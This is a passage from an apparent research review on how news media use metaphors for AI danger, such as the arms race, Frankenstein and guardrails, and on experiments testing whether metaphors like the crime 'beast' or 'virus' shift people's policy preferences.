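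Researchers often coin such metaphors for their own measurements. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) applies an "AI anxiety index" to headlines in European and American newspapers. The researchers use "alien" to mean AI that journalists portray as autonomous, opaque and independent of humans.

### The arms race in the news

Researchers have come closer to measuring how often the arms race metaphor appears than any other metaphor for AI danger. For *Contending Frames*, a 2021 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American sources between 2012 and 2020. Of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, only 2.6 percent used any of the four frames they searched for. The most common frame was competition, which appeared 1,702 times, or about once for every 74 articles that mentioned AI. "Killer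 robots" appeared 480 times.

A computer search identified the competition frame by finding terms such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "battle" and "rivalry" within 20 characters of a mention of AI. The total therefore includes coverage of companies in a "battle for talent", and it does not separate out the articles that used "arms race" itself. The search would also have missed the sentence "AI has set off a dangerous new arms race", because 29 characters separate the two terms.

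Competition talk peaked as a share of AI coverage in 2015, then fell and leveled off, and was 1.3 percent in 2020. Readers may still have come across it more often, because total AI coverage had grown so much. Of the 1,702 occurrences, 728 were in 2020 alone.

PR Newswire has the most occurrences, with 380, followed by Forbes with 230 and CNN with 119. The New York Times has 105 and Fox News has 23. PR Newswire distributes press releases that companies pay to send out. Together with two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, it accounts for 30 percent of the total. Much of the race language therefore came from companies announcing that they were in a race, rather than from journalists, and probably few ordinary readers saw it.

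In The New York Times, the killer-robot metaphor appeared 121 times, more often than the competition metaphor. But the search for killer robots also counted any article with "ban" or "prohibition" near a mention of AI, which mixes the image with the policy. These data would therefore show a link between killer-robot stories and bans partly because Imbrie and colleagues defined the stories that way.

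Another count often cited for the arms race metaphor measures how many articles covered a topic, rather than how many used the metaphor. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) examined 3,098 articles from The New York Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo, published between January 2010 and May 2021. A program sorted the articles into 14 groups by vocabulary, and the researchers named each group based on its ten most typical words. Two people then coded 210 articles by hand and agreed with the program's choice 90 percent of the time.

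One group, with 112 articles, covers China and international competition over AI. Nguyen and Hekman link its rise around 2016 partly to claims about a new "arms race" or "A.I. cold war". The group's ten typical words include "Chinese", "trade" and "security", but not "arms" or "race", so a report on trade talks could easily belong to it without using either metaphor.

### Danger and caution since ChatGPT

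Both of those studies stop before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared the six months before the release with the six months after it. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. After the release, coverage rose tenfold and journalists linked AI more closely with danger. The kinds of threat they described and the human qualities they gave to AI also changed.

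Ryazanov and colleagues used frame semantics, in which a "frame" is the scene that a word brings to mind. In the question "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" brings to mind somebody who warns and something they warn about. A program labeled these frames in 49,120 sentences, and two people then read samples of the sentences about danger and about AI as a human-like agent. This method shows what role AI plays in a sentence, which a word search cannot. But the program processed only sentences that mentioned AI by name, so it would have missed "The genie is out of the bottle" if a columnist wrote that as a separate sentence.

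News coverage expressed concern about losing control of AI before ChatGPT was released. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes an analysis by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz of 30 years of AI coverage in The New York Times. They found growing concern about loss of control, alongside hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare.

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison between countries. It covers 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East from January 2022 to September 2024. The sample has 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 on other subjects for comparison, though the abstract describes all 12,924 as being about AI. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, summarized each article's moral in one sentence and reduced that to a few keywords. An article counted as cautionary if any of its keywords were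 on a list that included "risk", "safety", "accountability" and "trust".

North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than articles from elsewhere to have a cautionary moral. Much of that gap seems to reflect the generally negative tone of North American newspapers, since it shrank to 5.0 points when Piper and Pearman compared articles of similar tone. The models rated 33 percent of North American AI articles as negative, compared with 41 percent of North American articles on other subjects. The second figure is hard to interpret because the instructions printed in the paper are for rating how a story presents AI, and the comparison stories are mainly about something else.

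At the other extreme, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a content analysis that found hardly any talk of risk in Chinese state-aligned media. Readers in Toronto and Beijing could therefore bring quite different expectations to the same metaphor.

Language models can code thousands of articles, too many for a team of students to read, but they also make errors. GPT-4o and Gemini coded the same articles, yet their lists of the most common keywords overlapped only modestly. In the paper's regression results, the odds that GPT-4o gave an article a cautionary keyword were about half the odds for Gemini. This difference is nearly as large as the one between North American and Chinese newspapers. North American coverage was more cautious with either model, so the comparison between regions is fairly reliable, but the share of articles that count as cautionary depends heavily on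 which model coded them.

Human judges checked the keywords for 100 of the articles and rated 96 percent of GPT-4o's and 82 percent of Gemini's as at least moderately relevant. The models therefore seldom wrote nonsense, but the check didn't measure how often they missed a moral that a human reader would have seen. The keywords also describe an article's moral rather than its metaphors, so a column about a genie and a report on a privacy fine could both end up under "caution".

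Cautious newspaper coverage of AI may also have little to do with monster metaphors. In *Disappointment or hype*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied three leading American dailies and found a cautious tone, with more attention to everyday uses and present effects than to speculative futures. Coverage was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were those who developed or sold it.

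### A changing stock of metaphors

The linguist Brigitte Nerlich has followed metaphors for AI on her blog, Making Science Public, for several years. In *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI*, she compares lists she made with the help of the chatbot Claude in 2024 and 2025. The 2024 list has many magical metaphors, including crystal balls, oracles, wizards and a "storytelling djinn", a genie that represents creative power rather than a threat. It also includes Pandora's box and the nuclear bomb as rather vague warnings. By 2025 the typical metaphors were critical and down to earth, such as a blurry JPEG, snake oil, fast food and plastic.

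Nerlich thinks this change matters for policy because a specific metaphor helps people discuss a particular harm and what to do about it, whereas they can read any worry into a vague one. If she is right, the genie and Pandora's box may be being replaced by metaphors that suggest consumer protection or environmental rules more than containment.

The evidence for the change is thin, however. Nerlich drew the 2024 list from public talk about chatbots and the 2025 list from academic papers, whose writers tend to be critical, so some of the shift could come from the difference in sources. She gives examples but doesn't count how often anyone used them. She also gave no figures in an earlier post, where she wrote that people often spoke of a "global AI race" and that some "even" talked about an arms race (Nerlich, 2024), which suggests that talk of an arms race was rarer.

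Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, provides a possible codebook for counting these metaphors. Stone sorted 685 metaphors from a linguistic database into 49 types, including WAR, JOURNEY/RACE, ANIMAL/BEAST and MYTHICAL/CLASSICAL, and checked them against 82 earlier studies of political language. Stone treats "arms race" as a blend of WAR and RACE, which fits the metaphor's ability to suggest two opposing policies. Pandora's box would presumably go under MYTHICAL/CLASSICAL and a leash under ANIMAL/BEAST, but Frankenstein's monster doesn't clearly fit any type. Stone has not yet tested whether two coders would classify the metaphors the same way, and the paper doesn't count metaphors in news coverage.

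Thorough counting also turns up many metaphors that nobody would notice. *Discovering Conceptual Metaphors Across Topics and Media Types* (2026) groups the metaphors in media texts into clusters. In one of the highest-ranked clusters for texts about abortion, news stories are described as physical objects that reporters have "buried" or that have "resurfaced". A full count for AI would also include many ordinary metaphors, such as systems that "learn" and companies that "launch" products, and researchers would have to pick out the few that might affect policy.

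None of the studies described here reports how often "genie", "leash", "handcuffs", "cage" or "brakes" appears in AI news. For Frankenstein, Pandora's box and the arms race, they count only the broader categories that include these metaphors. "Guardrails" may well be the most common of these metaphors in 2026, but Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent academic work, found no metaphor study that focuses on "guardrails" or "alignment" in discussions of AI safety.

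### Coding three headlines from 2026

To test the predictions about policy, a coder needs to record a metaphor's image, what the writer applies it to, whether the writer agrees with the comparison, and which policy comes with it. The table does this for three headlines from 2026, which are, in order, from Patricca's column, Welborn's column, and Londono's post for the Cato Institute.

| Headline | Metaphor | Applied to | Writer's attitude | Policy |
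|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Time to rein in our Frankenstein monster" | Monster, reins | AI | Accepts it | Restraint, but no particular law |
| "Super Intelligence Doomers Want to Control a Monster That Doesn't Exist" | Monster | Superintelligence | Rejects it | Against controls |
| "We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?" | Guardrails | Rules for AI, then rules for the state | Accepts it, and extends it to the government | Limits on the state's power over AI companies |

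A search for "monster" would count two of these headlines together, although Patricca wants more control of AI and Welborn makes fun of the idea. Obozintsev's definition would probably separate them, since only Patricca's headline suggests a need for precaution. But it would also include Frampton's headline, "Ignoring AI warning could be the death of us all", which has no metaphor for AI. Frampton retells the myth of Pandora in the column itself, so a study limited to headlines would miss it.

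The policy column is the hardest to fill in. The headline on Patricca's article suggests reining AI in, while the article itself blames Victor Frankenstein for abandoning his creature, which sounds more like a duty of care. Newspaper editors often write the headlines, so Patricca may not have written this one. The coder should decide before starting whether to code the headline or the article.

Some metaphors point to two policies at once. Making Science Public quotes a 2025 headline, "Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on a dangerous path". Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, asked whether guardrails would help if the path itself is dangerous, and whether people should move to a different one. A coder focusing on the guardrails would record light regulation, while one focusing on the path might record a pause or a ban.

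The large studies do not report which policies each article mentions. Cools and colleagues came closest. They noted both metaphors and proposed solutions as they read, but they used these notes to build their ten frames and then counted the frames. If researchers also recorded the policies mentioned in a few thousand articles, they could say whether monster metaphors appear alongside bans more often than alongside licensing.

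How often a metaphor appears in news coverage does not show how it affects readers. Chuan and colleagues say they do not assume that coverage causes opinion. Someone may read "guardrails" without noticing the metaphor, or be frightened by Patricca's monster and still never support a law or contact a legislator.

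## Crime as a beast or a virus: the model experiment and its replications

Most claims that metaphors steer people towards particular policies rest on an experiment about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave people a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison and asked what the city should do. Half of them read that crime was a wild beast, and half that it was a virus. The beast group more often asked for police and prisons, while the virus group more often asked for better schools and less poverty. Another team later ran four experiments and found no such effect. The dispute between the two teams gives a fair idea of how much metaphors for AI might affect support for safety policies.

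### The original experiments

Thibodeau and Boroditsky began by asking 28 people how to deal with a literal beast or virus. Everyone who imagined a beast preying on a city wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it. Everyone who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading, for example through vaccines and better hygiene. Based on these answers, they predicted that people would favor enforcement when crime was described as a beast and social reform when it was described as a virus.

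In the first experiment, 485 students read the report. One version began "Crime is a wild beast preying on the city of Addison" and later described crime as "lurking in" every neighborhood. The other described crime as a virus "infecting" the city and "plaguing" its neighborhoods. Both gave the same statistics, including a rise in murders from 330 in 2004 to over 500 in 2007. The students wrote their own suggestions, and two coders sorted these without knowing which version each student had read. In the beast group, 74 percent of suggestions favored enforcement, compared with 56 percent in the virus group.

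The students also underlined the part of the report that had influenced them most. Most chose the crime statistics, and only 15 students (3 percent) underlined the metaphor. In three later experiments with a metaphor in the text, 7, 15 and 10 percent of participants credited it.

The second experiment is closer to a clean test because the two versions differed by a single word. One said "Crime is a beast ravaging the city of Addison", and the other replaced "beast" with "virus". In the beast group, 71 percent suggested enforcement, compared with 54 percent in the virus group. Many people had simply asked for more police, which could mean more arrests or more officers acting as role models for the young. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had also asked what a police officer's role was, and used the answers to reclassify the unclear suggestions, which changed the figures to 59 percent for the beast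 group and 37 percent for the virus group.

Two other experiments found limits to the effect. In one, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that contained neither word. The synonym task made no difference, with 64 percent of one group and 65 percent of the other favoring enforcement. So people apparently have to read that crime is a beast, rather than just think about beasts, for the metaphor to affect their views.

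The position of the metaphor also mattered. When it came in the first sentence, 40 percent of the beast group and 22 percent of the virus group chose to look further into the police or the prisons rather than schools or the economy. When the same sentence came last, the figures were 31 and 36 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor affects how people interpret what comes after it. For instance, participants read that the city's "defense systems" had weakened, which suggests something different to a reader thinking of wild animals than to one thinking of disease.

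### Choosing from a list

People who have to invent a remedy may write down the first one that comes to mind, even if they would prefer another on reflection. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) therefore asked 939 people to choose from a list of four or five policies, including more street patrols, longer prison sentences, education reform, and welfare and job programs. An enforcement policy was the first choice of 42 percent of the beast group and 31 percent of the virus group, a gap of 11 points compared with 17 or 18 earlier.

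Some of these people then had to fill in the missing word in the report's opening sentence, and 47 percent remembered it. Of those who remembered, 54 percent had chosen a policy that fitted their metaphor, compared with 56 percent of those who had forgotten, so the metaphor seemed to influence both groups about equally. Thibodeau and Boroditsky took this as evidence that metaphors work covertly, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone may notice a word while reading and be unable to recall it a few minutes later.

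The beast metaphor also affected political groups differently, raising support for enforcement by 12 or 13 points among Democrats and independents but lowering it by 3 points among Republicans. The sample included only 155 Republicans, too few for a firm conclusion, but Thibodeau and Boroditsky found a reliable difference after adding data from 2011. They suspect that Republicans already had firm opinions on crime and that Democrats would be equally hard to move on an issue they cared about.

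The results also varied for reasons that had little to do with the metaphor. Two of the experiments used the same five options, yet 76 percent of people chose enforcement in one and 39 percent in the other. One difference was that people dragged the options into a box in the first experiment and reordered them in place in the second. Thibodeau and Boroditsky do not explain this 37-point gap, which is more than three times the effect they attribute to the metaphor.

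### Why a version without a metaphor matters

The early experiments compared two metaphors with each other, so they can't show which one changed people's views. Suppose 74 percent of people favor enforcement after reading "beast" and 56 percent after reading "virus". If 56 percent would also favor it after a plain report, only the beast metaphor had an effect. If 74 percent would, only the virus metaphor did. If 65 percent would, the beast metaphor raised support by 9 points and the virus metaphor lowered it by 9.

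Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a third opening, "Crime is a problem". They also suspected that phrases such as "in good shape" and "succumbed to crime" had kept the beast or the virus in people's minds, so they wrote one report with these phrases and one without them for each opening.

In two of their four experiments, Steen and colleagues had people rank the policies both before and after reading the report. They counted how many of each person's top two policies were enforcement policies, which gives a score from 0 to 2. The average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 among 253 Dutch participants and from 0.75 to 1.15 among 259 Americans. Reading about a crime wave made people want more enforcement, but whether the report called crime a beast, a virus or a problem made no detectable difference to the size of the increase.

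Answering the same questions twice might have affected the results, so the third experiment, with 252 people, dropped the first ranking. It also found no effect of the metaphor. The three experiments were too small to rule out a small effect, since each had less than a 30 percent chance of detecting one. Steen and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 967 people and ran a fourth experiment with 1,026. The average scores were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem. Enforcement was the first choice of 53 percent of the beast group, 55 percent of the virus group and 56 percent of the problem group. The phrases that might have supported the metaphor made no difference to these results.

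Steen and colleagues left open the possibility that metaphors sometimes matter. Three of the five policies counted as enforcement, which may have tilted the answers. They also suggested that people may rely on a metaphor only when they need it to understand a subject, and most people feel that they understand crime.

### The reply and the disputed option

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, blamed the missing effect largely on one of the five policy options, developing neighborhood watch programs and doing more community outreach. Both teams had counted this option as enforcement. In the earlier study, 35 people had rated it 59 on a scale from 0 (all reform) to 100 (all enforcement). In 2014, a new group of 242 people rated it 37. Ratings of the other four policies hardly changed.

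Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined a new experiment on 526 people with part of the data from Steen's fourth experiment. Neighborhood watch was the first choice of 20 percent of the beast group and 32 percent of the virus group. If it counts as enforcement, the virus metaphor seems to increase support for enforcement, the opposite of the original finding. The beast group chose enforcement more often, as expected, when neighborhood watch was counted as reform (34.0 percent, against 29.6 percent of the virus group).

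The 4.4-point gap is weak evidence, because with groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found a statistically reliable effect with a model that also accounted for age, sex and politics. But a computer program had selected that model from many candidates, and nearly all of the estimated effect was among women.

A further experiment avoided the problem by dropping the disputed option. When 521 people chose between street patrols and education reform, 61.0 percent of the beast group and 53.4 percent of the virus group picked patrols. Thibodeau and Boroditsky tested whether more than half of all answers fitted the metaphor and got a result that chance would produce about 4 times in 100. Comparing the two percentages directly gives a weaker result, which chance would produce about 8 times in 100. A small effect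 is still the most likely explanation, but the evidence for it is not strong.

The table shows the share of people who favored enforcement in the main experiments where the metaphor appeared in the opening sentence. The combined data for 2015 include some of the 2014 participants.

| Study | How people answered | Beast | Virus | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, first experiment | Own words | 74% | 56% | 18 |
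| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one-word change | Own words | 71% | 54% | 17 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013, three experiments | Four or five options | 42% | 31% | 11 |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014, fourth experiment | Five options | 53% | 55% | −2 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, combined data | Five options, one recoded | 34% | 30% | 4 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, final experiment | Two options | 61% | 53% | 8 |

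In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that the metaphor made a bigger difference than party did. The metaphor shifted support for enforcement by about 20 points, while Republicans were only 8 points more likely than other people to favor it. But by 2015, they estimated that the metaphor's effect was 5 to 7 points, smaller than the party gap of 10 to 20. They noted that they had changed only one word, whereas real speakers repeat and elaborate their metaphors.

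They also objected to the before-and-after measure and to the version without a metaphor. People who answer a question twice, they argued, may stick to their first answer to seem consistent, or change it because they think the researcher wants them to. A before-and-after measure also isn't needed, they said, to show that wording matters, because random assignment already makes the groups alike. Comparing randomly assigned groups does show whether the two wordings lead to different answers, but not whether either one changed anybody's mind.

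They objected that "problem", the word used in the plain version, isn't neutral. When 248 people rated how severe each description made crime seem, "beast" scored 80 out of 100, "virus" 78 and "problem" only 58. Replacing "beast" with "problem" therefore removes the metaphor but also makes crime sound less serious. "Horrific problem" scored 81, which makes it a better match, although people also found it a far more ordinary way to talk about crime. The objection carries less weight because Steen and colleagues found no difference between "beast" and "problem" that the milder word could explain.

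A study of how calling AI a "monster" affects readers would need to compare the word with a literal phrase that sounds equally alarming, such as "extremely dangerous system". Otherwise, any effect could come from the alarm rather than the metaphor.

### Recognizing what a metaphor implies

People recognize the policy that a metaphor suggests much more often than they adopt it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky measured recognition in 2013 with a matching task. They told 226 people that one city official called crime a beast and another called it a virus, and asked which of four policies each official probably supported. Enforcement policies were chosen by 87 percent of people for the official who said "beast" and by 40 percent for the official who said "virus". Overall, 57 percent of people made the expected choice for both officials, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed.

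In *Extended Metaphors are Very Persuasive*, Thibodeau, Berretta and Iyiewuare repeated the task with ten issues, including education, housing and income inequality. Each issue had two metaphors and two possible responses, and 81 percent of the matches between metaphor and response were as expected.

They then gave 988 other people the same ten stories. Some versions contained one of the metaphors, and people chose a response for themselves. Thibodeau and colleagues measured how often people chose the response that fitted the metaphor they had read. In the version of the crime story with plainly worded remedies, 59.0 percent of people chose education reform after reading "virus" and 51.9 percent after reading "beast", so 48.1 percent of the beast group chose police patrols. The average of the two fitting choices is

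(59.0 + 48.1) / 2 ≈ 53.6 percent.

If a metaphor had no influence, the score would be 50 percent. The gap between the groups is twice the score's distance from 50, or about 7 points here. Across all ten stories with plainly worded remedies, the score was 51.3 percent, a gap of less than 3 points. People in the matching task identified the fitting response 81 percent of the time, but reading the metaphor in a story made the other participants barely more likely to choose that response.

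The matching task would be an easy first test of the predictions for AI. Researchers could tell people that one senator calls AI a genie and another calls it Frankenstein's monster, then ask which policy each senator probably wants: containment, licensing, liability or a ban. If people can't match "genie" with containment when asked to, reading the word in the news is unlikely to make them favor containment. A successful match would show that they understand what the metaphor implies, but not that it affects their own policy views.

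### Remedies that echo the metaphor

Metaphors seem to have more influence when the proposed remedies use matching language. Some people in the ten-story experiment read remedies such as "treat the problem" by reforming education or "attack the problem" with more street patrols. With this wording, the share of answers that fitted the metaphor rose from 51.3 to 54.9 percent, so the gap between the two metaphor groups grew from under 3 percentage points to about 10.

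To test whether people simply like wording that matches the metaphor, Thibodeau and colleagues also swapped the verbs, so that the city would "treat" crime with street patrols and "attack" it with education reform. The score fell to 50.1 percent, which means the metaphor had no influence. Thibodeau (2016), in *Extended Metaphors are the Home Runs of Persuasion*, likewise found that people did not favor a remedy that echoed the metaphor's words, such as "treating" a crime virus by adding police, if the policy itself did not fit. For the metaphor to have an effect, both the wording and the policy have to suit it.

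The echo also has to belong clearly to one metaphor. In a story about a scientist, one version compared research to climbing a mountain and the other to solving a puzzle. The matching phrases, "gains ground" and "looks for connections", were easy to tell apart. With matching phrases, 72 percent of answers fitted the metaphor, compared with 50 percent when the phrases were swapped. For crime the figures were 55 and 51 percent, perhaps because the phrases could fit either metaphor, since doctors also attack viruses and vets also treat animals.

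The title *Extended Metaphors are Very Persuasive* is rather strong for these results. The three types of remedy differed overall by more than chance would easily explain, but with only ten stories, no two types differed reliably from each other. The scientist story also wasn't about policy. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a matching phrase reminds people of the metaphor just as they choose and connects it to one of the options.

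### Fresh and worn metaphors

If "guardrails" is now a dead metaphor, a fresher image might persuade more people. In *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support*, Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong (2022) compared worn and fresh metaphors in three experiments. They wrote a fictitious New York Times opinion piece urging the United Nations to intervene in a conflict between two invented countries, Ganin and Zamibia. Depending on the version, the whole region risked being "trapped" (a worn metaphor), "entangled" (a fresher one) or "involved" (plain wording) in war. Several other phrases varied in the same way.

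In the first two experiments, with 331 and 301 people, the wording had no direct effect on support for sending troops. The third repeated the second with 608 people and found that fresh metaphors reduced support. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was 4.89 with fresh metaphors, 5.38 with worn ones and 5.36 with plain wording. The difference between fresh and plain wording (d of about 0.36) is larger than most effects in this literature. A second measure, of whether people thought the intervention would be good for the United States, showed no reliable difference.

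Ahrens and colleagues also looked for indirect effects. In the second and third experiments, people who found the wording more novel tended to like the text more, and people who liked the text tended to support the policy. But in the third experiment, people liked the version with novel metaphors slightly less than the plain one, so novelty can apparently please some readers and irritate others. These links are correlations, and people who already favored intervention may have enjoyed an article that matched their views.

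All three versions recommended the same policy, so these experiments tested whether metaphors make an argument more persuasive, not whether different metaphors lead people to different policies, as the beast and the virus were meant to. Worn metaphors did no better or worse than plain wording in any of the three experiments. For AI, the results suggest that replacing "guardrails" with a more inventive image could lose support as easily as gain it.

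### The average effect across 91 experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. One meta-analysis covers 91 experiments on metaphors in politics from 2000 to 2017, with 34,783 participants. It is limited to experiments that had a version without a metaphor, so it includes all four of Steen's experiments but not the original beast and virus study. The average effect was a d of 0.11, about half of what researchers usually call small.

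The average combines two kinds of experiment. In 55 experiments, researchers changed metaphorical words, such as "battle" or "attack" in a text about politics, and the average d was 0.04. The other 36 tested whole frames built on a metaphorical idea, and the average d was 0.22. The "strategy" frame, for example, presents an election as a contest of tactics, much like a war, and can do so without any military words.

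The larger figure is weaker evidence about metaphors than it seems. The researchers classified frames as metaphorical by their names, so a "Pandora's box" frame could count as a metaphor even if the text never mentioned a box. These frames also often change what a text emphasizes as well as its wording. A d of 0.22 is therefore a reasonable guide to the effect a whole story about runaway AI might have, while 0.04 is a better guide to what the word "genie" might add to it.

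If 50 percent of people supported a policy after reading a plain text, and answers followed a bell curve, an effect of d = 0.04 would raise support to about 52 percent and an effect of d = 0.22 would raise it to about 59 percent.

Metaphorical words had a much larger effect on beliefs, such as how threatening something seems or who is to blame (d = 0.27), than on attitudes, which include policy preferences (d = 0.03). Neither kind of experiment found a reliable effect on what people intended to do, such as vote. A metaphor could therefore make AI seem more dangerous but barely change opinions about licensing. These averages may be too high, because journals tend to publish positive results. The average d was 0.13 for studies in journals and 0.05 for dissertations and other work, although that difference could be due to chance.

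### What to expect from metaphors for AI

If AI resembles the topics of these experiments, replacing a plain term with "genie" or "monster" should change support for a policy by a few percentage points at most. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in support from 50 to 55 percent, researchers would need about 1,560 readers for each version of the text, and for a rise to 52 percent they would need nearly 10,000. Finding no effect with 200 readers per version is therefore weak evidence that a single word has none, and much of any large effect found in an experiment that size may be due to luck or to other differences between the texts.

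A metaphor should have a larger effect when the proposed policy repeats it. For example, an article might call AI a genie and then propose to "keep the genie in the bottle" by cutting AI systems off from the internet. That article should raise support for containment more than one that also calls AI a genie but words the proposal plainly. "Keep the genie in the bottle by letting victims sue" should do little to raise support for liability, because lawsuits are not a form of containment. Most survey questions describe policies in plain language, which probably weakens the effect of any metaphor people read earlier. Bill titles can be more colorful, as with the AI Kill Switch Act, so a metaphor might matter more there.

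A metaphor may sway people less when they choose between AI policies than when they choose between police and schools. Enforcement and social reform have long appealed to different political camps, while containment and licensing are both ways of controlling AI companies, and many people may want both. But AI is newer and more technical than crime, and if Steen's suggestion is right, people may rely more on a metaphor to understand it. Experiments with texts about AI are needed to find out which difference matters more.

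## Experiments that describe AI as a runaway danger

In several experiments, researchers have given people a warning about AI and then asked what they thought of AI. Some researchers call these warnings "Pandora's box" messages, but the texts rarely contain metaphors. The experiments therefore measure how much a whole frightening message changes people's views, and a single frightening word would probably change them less.

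### An article about gadgets that read emotions

After counting news frames, Obozintsev ran an experiment on 176 students in March 2018. She made four versions of a New York Times article about software that recognizes people's emotions, adding benefits to one, dangers to another, both to a third and neither to the fourth.

The dangers in her Pandora's box version concern privacy. An insurance company might raise fees for customers who show signs of depression, and an employer might reprimand bored staff. The software does exactly what the insurer or employer wants, so nothing in the article runs out of control. A reader who took the warning seriously might ask for a privacy law, but would have little reason to want containment or a ban.

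The warning had no reliable effect on the students' fear or worry, or on whether they thought machines might come to control humans. The only effect Obozintsev found was that adding both the dangers and the benefits made students feel more hopeful and enthusiastic. But she ran about 36 tests, and chance alone would usually produce one or two such results. With about 44 students per version, she could reliably detect only fairly large differences between two versions (a d of about 0.6). She didn't ask about any policy.

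### One sentence, with and without a Terminator

Paul Brewer, who supervised the thesis, then worked with James Bingaman and others on the much larger survey of March 2020. In that survey, people who read one hopeful sentence about AI differed from people who read one fearful sentence by d = 0.17, and neither group differed reliably from the control group.

The control group's text was not entirely neutral, because everyone first read a definition of AI that mentioned "computers being able to think for themselves", which might already remind some people of a film about rebellious machines. The experiment also couldn't settle whether the fearful sentence had an effect of its own. People who read that sentence scored 0.09 lower than the control group on the 0-to-4 scale (d of about 0.1). With fewer than 500 people in each group, the researchers had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting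 an effect that small.

The researchers also showed some participants pictures. One group saw an Amazon Echo and the Siri logo, and another saw two friendly-looking robots. A third saw a Terminator with the logo of Skynet, the system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, along with Ultron, the robot villain of an *Avengers* film. None of these sets of pictures, including the one with the Terminator, reliably changed support for AI on its own.

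Support also depended on the combination of text and picture. It was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the hopeful sentence with the Echo and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the fearful sentence with Skynet and Ultron. That gap, a d of nearly 0.6, is more than three times the effect of the sentences alone. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that a matching text could help people interpret a picture they were unsure about. Similarly, in the crime experiments, a metaphor had more influence when the proposed remedy matched it.

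But these are the highest and lowest of 16 combinations, with only about 120 people in each. Even if neither the sentences nor the pictures had any effect, the two extremes would typically differ by about 0.3 by chance, so the true gap is probably well below 0.48.

The effect on support for a ban is unclear because the researchers averaged the answers on banning AI with those on development and funding. The average gap of 0.18 between the hopeful and fearful groups could come from a gap of 0.18 on each question, or from a gap of 0.54 on the ban and none on the other two. The second possibility is unlikely, since people who supported AI on one question tended to support it on the others. But the average can't rule it out, and 0.54 would be a substantial effect.

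The paper gives an overall average of 2.65, which cannot be correct because it is higher than the average of any of the four text groups. The group figures imply an overall average of about 2.5, which fits the paper's other statistics, so the mistake probably doesn't affect the comparisons between groups.

Brewer used the Pandora's box label again in a December 2022 survey of 1,035 Americans about AI image generators. The survey's experiment, reported in *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024), showed people real tweets. One came from an artist who was "extremely concerned" and another from CNN, about artists who were "furious" that companies had trained AI on their work. A third came from the founder of an AI company, who called AI art "real art". Some of the tweets changed opinions about image generators. But the tweets differed in author and picture as well as argument,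 so the wording alone may not explain the changes. The word "thief", a metaphor for an image generator, doesn't appear in the text of any of the tweets.

### Longer warnings

In May 2024, Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen surveyed 3,165 Americans using whole mock news articles, which resemble real coverage more closely than a single sentence does. A control group read only a definition of AI. The other participants also read either a 426-word article on AI's benefits or a 405-word article on its risks to jobs, health care, public safety and education. The researchers published the results in 2025 in *Science Communication* as *Framing Affects Support for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the United States*.

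The risk article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, while the benefits article raised it by 0.24. The risk article also raised support for federal regulation, but by only 0.21 points. The benefits article had no reliable effect on support for regulation.

The text of the paper gives the same two results, 0.24 and −0.67, for development and for a separate question on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. This is more likely a copying error than a coincidence, so the development figures need checking against the full tables in the paper's supplement.

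The effect on regulation can be converted to a d even without knowing how much individual answers varied. Chance would produce a result at least this large about 8 times in 1,000, which corresponds to an estimate 2.65 times its own margin of uncertainty (its standard error). With 877 people in the risk group and 1,330 in the control group,

d ≈ 2.65 × √(1/877 + 1/1,330) ≈ 0.12

If half of the control group favored regulation, an effect of this size would raise the share to about 55 percent. A full article about the dangers of AI raised support for regulation roughly as much as one would hope a very successful metaphor could.

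Even this estimate may be too high for ordinary readers. Palm and colleagues ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article. The control group had no article to read, so this rule removed impatient people only from the other two groups. If impatient people hold different views about AI, the groups were no longer comparable. The control group had about 500 more people than the hopeful group and 450 more than the fearful one, perhaps because of this rule or perhaps by design.

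The risk article was also broad. It included warnings, for example, that students might stop learning to write and spend more time with mobile devices than with teachers. A reader persuaded by that might want rules for schools but no restrictions on the most powerful models. The question on regulation covered only how important it was for the federal government to regulate AI's further development, so supporters of licensing, liability or a ban could all give the same answer.

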